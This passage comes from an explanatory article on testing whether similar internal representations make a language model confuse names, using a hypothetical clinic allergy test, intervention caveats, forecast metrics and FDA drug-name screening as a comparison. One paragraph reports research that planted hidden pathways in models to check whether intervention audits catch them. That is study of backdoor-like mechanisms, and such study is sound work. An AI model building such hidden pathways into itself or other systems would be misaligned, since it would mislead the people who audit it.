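Removing the target's name tests whether the subspace matters. If the model still answers correctly, it is using something the researchers have not found.

Sharpening attention means multiplying the attention scores by a number greater than 1 before the model turns them into weights. Suppose there are only two notes, and the target's scores 2.0 and the competitor's 1.8. Doubling both scores raises the target's weight from 55% to 60%. If the scores are swapped, doubling them lowers the target's weight from 45% to 40%. Sharpening therefore shifts weight toward whichever note already scores higher, which helps if that note is the target's and hurts if it is the competitor's.

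Researchers can separate the effects of similarity and spelling most clearly by changing similarity through training. They can invent two names, such as "Velun" and "Osdrick", and train two copies of the model on different biographies. In one copy's biographies, both people are retired pilots from the same island, and in the other's they have nothing in common. Both copies can then be tested on identical clinic notes, with the names spelled the same way. Graded rewordings of a request don't allow this, because their wording changes along with their meaning. Researchers have to confirm that the similarity between the names' internal representations differs between the copies and that both copies do equally well on other names.

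The table shows what each explanation of the errors predicts. The last column covers cases in which the model never properly encoded the target's allergy.

| Change | Similar representations | Blurred position | Similar spelling | Frequent names win | Fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove competitor's name | Fewer errors, mainly for internally similar pairs | No change | Fewer errors, mainly for similarly spelt pairs | Fewer errors, mainly for common competitors | No change |
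| Remove random subspace | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Remove target's name | More errors | More errors | More errors | More errors | Little change |
| Sharpen attention | Depends on which note scores higher | Fewer errors | Depends on which note scores higher | Depends on which note scores higher | No change |
| Train the two names apart | Fewer errors | No change | No change | No change | No change |

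Three explanations predict that removing the competitor's name will help, so an overall improvement is weak evidence for any one of them. To distinguish them, researchers have to check which pairs improve. The table omits a badly set decision threshold because the model always has to name an allergy. Such a threshold would matter if the question allowed "not recorded" as an answer.

### What the wrong answers reveal

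A wrong answer may give the competitor's allergy, a filler's allergy, an allergy nobody in the notes has, or no allergy. If the model picked at random from the other 11 clients, the competitor would account for 9% of the confusions. A higher share would not by itself show that similarity matters, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models often retrieve something from a nearby clause. The competitor should therefore be compared with the filler at the same distance from the target. If 40 of 100 wrong answers come from the competitor and 12 from that filler, distance cannot explain the gap.

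Cosine similarity is symmetric, so on its own it predicts that the model will mistake Niamh for Siobhan as often as Siobhan for Niamh. Suppose the first error occurs 30 times and the second 12 times, over equal numbers of independent trials. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so something else probably contributes, such as the frequency of the names or the length of their vectors. Researchers can test for a frequency effect by checking across many pairs whether the model usually substitutes the more common name for the rarer one.

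A third analysis tests whether accuracy recovers when the category changes, as it does in people. The target's note and the question stay the same, and only the four preceding notes differ. Before a question about Niamh, they might describe four people with Irish women's names or four with Japanese men's names. The interference hypothesis predicts fewer errors after the Japanese names. But errors might also fall because Niamh stands out as the only Irish name. A third version, with four names from four other languages, tests for this. If errors are low after the Japanese names but not after the mixed ones, standing out is the more likely reason. The allergies should be of the same kind throughout, or the model could use them to rule out wrong answers. Researchers who want categories other than names could adapt Chattaraj and Raj's material, which has 46 categories with 478 to 624 real examples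 each.

### Ceilings and graders

An effect of similarity is hard to detect when the model rarely makes errors. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025, scored 99% on one task with dissimilar distractors and 98% with similar ones. On an analogy task, similar distractors reduced overall accuracy from 52% to 21%. Current models would probably answer all the questions about 12 short notes correctly, so researchers can add the same number of fillers to every cell until the model makes some errors. They can also measure how much more probability the model assigns to the right answer than to the competitor's. A smaller gap may reveal an effect before any errors occur, but it may never lead to an error.

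Automatic graders also make errors. If a grader rejects 2% of correct answers, a true error rate of 5% appears as 6.9%. This does little harm to the comparison if it happens equally often in every cell. But a grader that is a language model might also confuse Siobhan with Niamh, which would produce the pattern the test is meant to detect. If the allergies come from a fixed list, a simple word search can do most of the grading. People can then grade a sample from each cell without knowing which cell it came from.

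### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can push a model into a state that it never reaches by reading text. Suppose that all natural vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods produce such unnatural states. Some are harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Removing half of a note's name may also create an unnatural state.

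Measuring how unnatural an altered vector is doesn't reliably show whether an intervention worked through the intended mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on ordinary test prompts, but some interventions activated them. On one of two tasks, two standard measures of distance from natural vectors did worse than chance at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.21–0.46.

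Liu and Chen's own check works better. It keeps later neurons within the range they show in ordinary runs and tests whether the effect survives. The AUC was 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons out of that range. It fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one method that searches for the most effective direction. This difference favours a simple removal, fixed in advance, over a search for the change that reduces errors most.

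The result also depends on how much of a signal is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt removes different amounts of its signal. They tested true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed, and 52 of those normally opposed the signal. Removing the signal therefore weakened the opposition to it, which can make the signal look less important than it is. In the clinic test, researchers could remove 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the signal for the competitor's name. A steady change in errors across these levels would be more convincing than a jump at one of them.

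The real removal and its controls should cover the same range of strengths. When Kadu and colleagues compared two ways of intervening, one seemed to have a particular blind spot in 105 of 185 runs. After they matched the ranges, the number fell to 9.

The effect of changing one component can also depend on the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one prompt into another. It ranked the components of several models by importance, once for each direction of copying. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 on a task whose prompts differed by one word, but at only 0.10 in one model with less similar prompts. Researchers who use patching should therefore copy activity between notes that differ only in the competitor's name.

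Two interventions may also overlap in what they correct. Kadu and colleagues' remedy is to run all four combinations and calculate:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither

Testing two changes separately cannot reveal whether they correct the same interference. Suppose the log odds of a correct answer are 1.0 with no change, 2.0 after removing the competitor's name, 1.2 after sharpening attention and 2.0 after both. The interaction is 2.0 − 2.0 − 1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2. Sharpening attention raised the log odds by 0.2 on its own but added nothing once the name was removed, so both changes were probably correcting the same interference.

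*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) stresses that an intervention result is an average over particular tests, so researchers should state which notes, layers and intervention strengths the result covers. Lin and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*, ask researchers to state the assumptions behind any causal claim. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section that did this. The clinic test, for instance, assumes that the subspace encodes names and little else. Researchers can check this by removing the competitor's name and asking about a filler's allergy. If the model gets the allergy wrong more often, the removal has damaged more than the name.

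## Judging whether the predictions are good enough to use

An experiment like the clinic test could prove that similar representations cause confusion and still not help developers predict it. Suppose internal similarity causes errors, and its correlation is 0.5 with error rates and 0.9 with similarity in spelling. If spelling affects errors only through internal similarity, its correlation with error rates is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Internal similarity then explains 25% of the variation in error rates, and spelling explains about 20%. Measuring internal similarity would therefore explain only about 5 percentage points more of the variation than comparing spellings.

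### Measuring the gain

Developers can measure how much internal similarity improves predictions by fitting two statistical models to the same errors. One uses only simple predictors, such as spelling, frequency and prompt length, and the other also uses internal similarity. The improvement is the difference in how well they predict errors on cases not used to fit either model. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for this comparison, because with enough pairs even a tiny effect is significant.

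Developers should split the names into fitting and test sets before pairing them. If they split the pairs at random instead, the same difficult names would appear in both sets, so the test cases wouldn't be new. With 600 names, setting aside 120 for testing leaves 114,960 pairs for fitting and 7,140 test pairs in which both names are new. The other 57,600 pairs combine a fitting name with a test name and belong in neither set.

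A forecast that works for new names may still fail on a new topic. Spelling may matter more for drugs than for people, so a developer could fit the forecast on people's names and test it on drugs and companies. The hardest test uses a language model that was not used to fit the forecast. A cosine similarity of 0.6 may be high in one model and average in another, so it is safer to use each pair's rank within its model. If the gain disappears on the new model, the forecast may still be useful for the old one, but developers will have to collect new error data for every model they want to cover.

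### Log loss and calibration

Log loss measures the quality of a forecast's probabilities. If the forecast gives a pair a probability p of causing an error, the loss for that pair is −ln(p) when the error occurs and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. The log loss is the average of these losses over all pairs, and lower is better. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often errors occur. For example, about 30% of the pairs it rates at 30% should cause errors.

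In this invented example, 4 of 20 pairs cause errors. Three of the four are among the ten pairs with the highest internal similarity.

| Forecast | Ten most similar pairs (3 errors) | Ten least similar pairs (1 error) | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| C | 90% | 1% | 0.66 | 1.06 |

Forecast A is calibrated but gives every pair the same probability. B is also calibrated, and it separates riskier pairs from safer ones. C ranks the pairs exactly as B does, so it has the same AUC, but it is so overconfident that its log loss is twice that of A. C would be good enough for deciding which pairs to test first, but bad for estimating the number of errors, because its probabilities add up to about nine errors instead of four.

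When errors are rare, even a useless forecast has a low log loss. If 1% of pairs cause errors, giving every pair a probability of 1% results in a log loss of 0.056. Lowering this by only 0.005 is a 9% reduction, so it helps to report the gain as a share of this baseline loss.

Probabilities from an experiment also need recalibrating before ordinary use. The clinic test has equal numbers of trials in every band of similarity, but very similar names are probably much rarer in real notes.

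### Choosing 1,000 pairs to test

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of entities, 100 of which cause errors, and can test only 1,000 pairs. Choosing pairs at random would find about 10 of the errors. The other numbers in the table are hypothetical.

| How the developer chooses | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 |
| Most similar spelling | 40 | 60 |
| Highest internal similarity | 50 | 50 |
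| Both combined | 55 | 45 |

Any sensible score beats random choice here, so the relevant comparison is between spelling alone and both scores combined. Adding internal similarity finds 15 more errors, and whether this is worth the cost depends on how else the developer could spend the money. If measuring internal similarity costs as much as testing 200 pairs, the developer could instead test the next 200 pairs on the spelling list. If 2% of those cause errors, this would find 4 more. The gain of 15 therefore justifies the cost, but a gain of 3 would do so only if those errors were much more harmful than the others.

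Small differences between the methods may also be due to chance. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors found by internal similarity are ones that spelling misses, and that spelling finds 15 that internal similarity misses. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Developers can count the missed errors only if they have tested every pair in at least one trial set.

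### How regulators compare drug names

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they have to judge a new drug name before anyone has had a chance to confuse it with another. Pharmacies in the United States fill roughly one prescription in a thousand with the wrong drug, mostly because two names look or sound alike, according to *TOP-MEDS CERT*, a report on tools for safer medication (Lambert, Abrams and colleagues, 2017).

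The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a program called POCA (Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis). POCA gives each pair of names one score for similarity in sound and one for similarity in spelling, both from 0 to 100, and averages them. Morphine and hydromorphone score 36 for sound and 76 for spelling, which makes 56 overall, according to Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*. The spelling score gives extra weight to the first letters. The FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) sets these thresholds for the combined score:

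| Score | Similarity | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | High | Treats the pair as a concern, because different strengths and doses often fail to prevent mix-ups |
| 55–69 | Moderate | Checks whether the drugs' strengths or doses overlap, then compares the names in more detail |
| 54 or less | Low | Generally accepts the name, unless other evidence suggests that people might confuse it |

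The FDA bases the threshold of 55 on validation of the algorithms, and notes that names involved in real mix-ups tend to be more alike than other names. But Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) write in *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* that regulators' screening methods "lack empirical validation". Both statements may be fair, because confused names can score higher on average even if the score doesn't predict well which names people will confuse.

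*Predicting Look- and Sound-Alike Medication Errors* (Lambert, 1997) tested edit distance, the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one drug name into another. The distance between Zantac and Xanax is 3. Lambert compared 969 pairs from published lists of confusing names with 969 random pairs. With a limit of five edits, the method caught 84% of the listed pairs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the random ones.

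The test was easier than real screening. Some of the pairs were listed because experts had judged them confusingly similar, so the result is partly circular. Some of the random names were long phrases, such as "poliovirus vaccine inactivated enhanced potency", which are more than five edits away from any short name. Even if the false-alarm rate held up in practice, the test would have flagged about 1.3 million harmless pairs, because the United States had about 15,000 drug names at the time, which make about 112 million pairs.

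### Predicting errors in pharmacies

Laboratory tests on people offer stronger evidence. Lambert and colleagues (2017) tested how well 80 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and lay people could see, hear or remember drug names under difficult conditions. The results explained 37% of the variation in how often a large pharmacy chain confused particular pairs of names, and 45% at a second chain. The second result is reassuring in the same way that a successful test on a new language model would be.

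Predicting how often people confuse a given drug name with any other was harder. In the 2025 study, Lambert and colleagues tested 37 pharmacists and technicians on 77 names. The average error rate on the tests correlated at 0.50 with the error rate in a national pharmacy chain, accounting for 25% of the variation.

These tests measured people's errors, not the similarity of the names. The closest equivalent for a language model is a quick behavioural test, such as a few short but difficult prompts about each pair. Such a test is therefore another alternative to internal similarity for predicting errors.

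Frequency also matters. *Auditory Perception of Drug Names* (Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments from the 2000s in which 74 physicians repeated 197 drug names they heard over background chatter. A statistical model predicted how often they got each name right from the noise level, their familiarity with the name, how often doctors prescribed the drug, and how many similar names there were and how common those were. It explained 48% of the variation between names. The researchers tested the model on the same answers they used to fit it, so it would probably do worse on new names.

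When the physicians mistakenly gave the name of another real drug, that drug was more commonly prescribed than the right one in 91% of the cases where Lambert and colleagues knew how often it was prescribed. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two names is more likely to replace the other. A forecast for a language model should therefore include the frequency of each name, not only their average.

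### What the scores missed

Karet ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names from two official lists of drugs that people have mixed up. Only 48% of the pairs scored 70 or higher, and 6% scored below 55, including metformin and metronidazole at 46. For 72% of the individual names, POCA scored at least one other drug higher than the listed partner. Similarity in spelling and sound therefore doesn't reliably predict which similar name people will choose by mistake. However, the FDA developed POCA for brand names, so generic names may not be a fair test of its thresholds.

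Some low-scoring pairs are alike in other ways. Olanzapine and quetiapine score only 54, but both treat psychosis. A language model may represent such drugs similarly because they appear in similar contexts. If so, internal similarity could identify risky pairs that spelling misses, and these pairs are a good place to check whether it improves the predictions.

Other errors depend on how people use the names. In November 2025, a UK safety alert warned that staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug. This happens partly because penicillamine appears above penicillin in alphabetical menus, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Are electronic prescribing systems increasing the risk of ‘look-alike sound-alike’ medication errors?*. Position in a prompt can similarly mislead a language model.

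A hospital study in Lambert and colleagues' 2017 report gives an idea of how many errors involve less similar names. A program searched a year of orders for drugs that didn't fit any of the patient's diagnoses but had a similar name to one that did. It sorted the alerts into ten levels of name similarity, and clinicians checked patients' records for all the alerts at some levels and a sample at others. The estimates in the last column of the table assume that the unchecked alerts at each level included the same share of real errors as the checked ones.

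| Name similarity | Alerts | Checked | Real errors | Estimated errors in all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 (lowest) | 2,104 | 285 | 14 | 94 |
| Levels 4–6 | 208 | 164 | 7 | 7 |
| Levels 7–10 (highest) | 57 | 57 | 39 | 39 |

A hospital that checked only the top four levels would find a real error behind 68% of the alerts, but it would miss about 100 of the estimated 140 errors. The estimate for the lowest levels is rough because it is based on 14 confirmed cases. Still, most of the errors probably involved less similar names, because there were many more of those alerts.

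### Untested pairs and retrained models

Developers can use a similarity score to choose which pairs to test, but they cannot use it to prove that the remaining pairs are safe. In the triage example, 9,000 pairs remain untested. If the developer tests 200 of them at random and finds no errors, there could still be up to about 130 errors in the 9,000, at 95% confidence. To rule out ten or more errors at the same confidence, the developer would need to test about 2,300 pairs at random and find no errors.

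The FDA likewise warns that finding no errors in a small study of simulated prescriptions is not conclusive. Showing that a name's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 26,000 participants, if the true rate were half that. Nor does the agency treat a low POCA score as proof of safety. If people misread a proposed name as an existing one in a simulation, reviewers move the pair into the moderate group and examine it more closely. Developers could likewise examine any pair that fails a test, even if its similarity score is low. They should also include random pairs in every round of testing, since testing only high-scoring pairs would never reveal errors between low-scoring ones.

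Developers have to recalculate the scores whenever they retrain the model. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, learning new places moved the vectors for old ones, and Olah and colleagues found that accidental overlaps differed between training runs. The relationship between similarity and errors may change too. Retesting a fixed set of pairs after each update would show whether the ranking and the calibration still hold.

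A screening tool needs maintenance even for drug names, whose spelling stays the same. The FDA updates the main name databases in its POCA tool every month, according to *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program*. In 2016 the agency also revised the spelling score because electronic prescribing had changed the kinds of mistakes people made.
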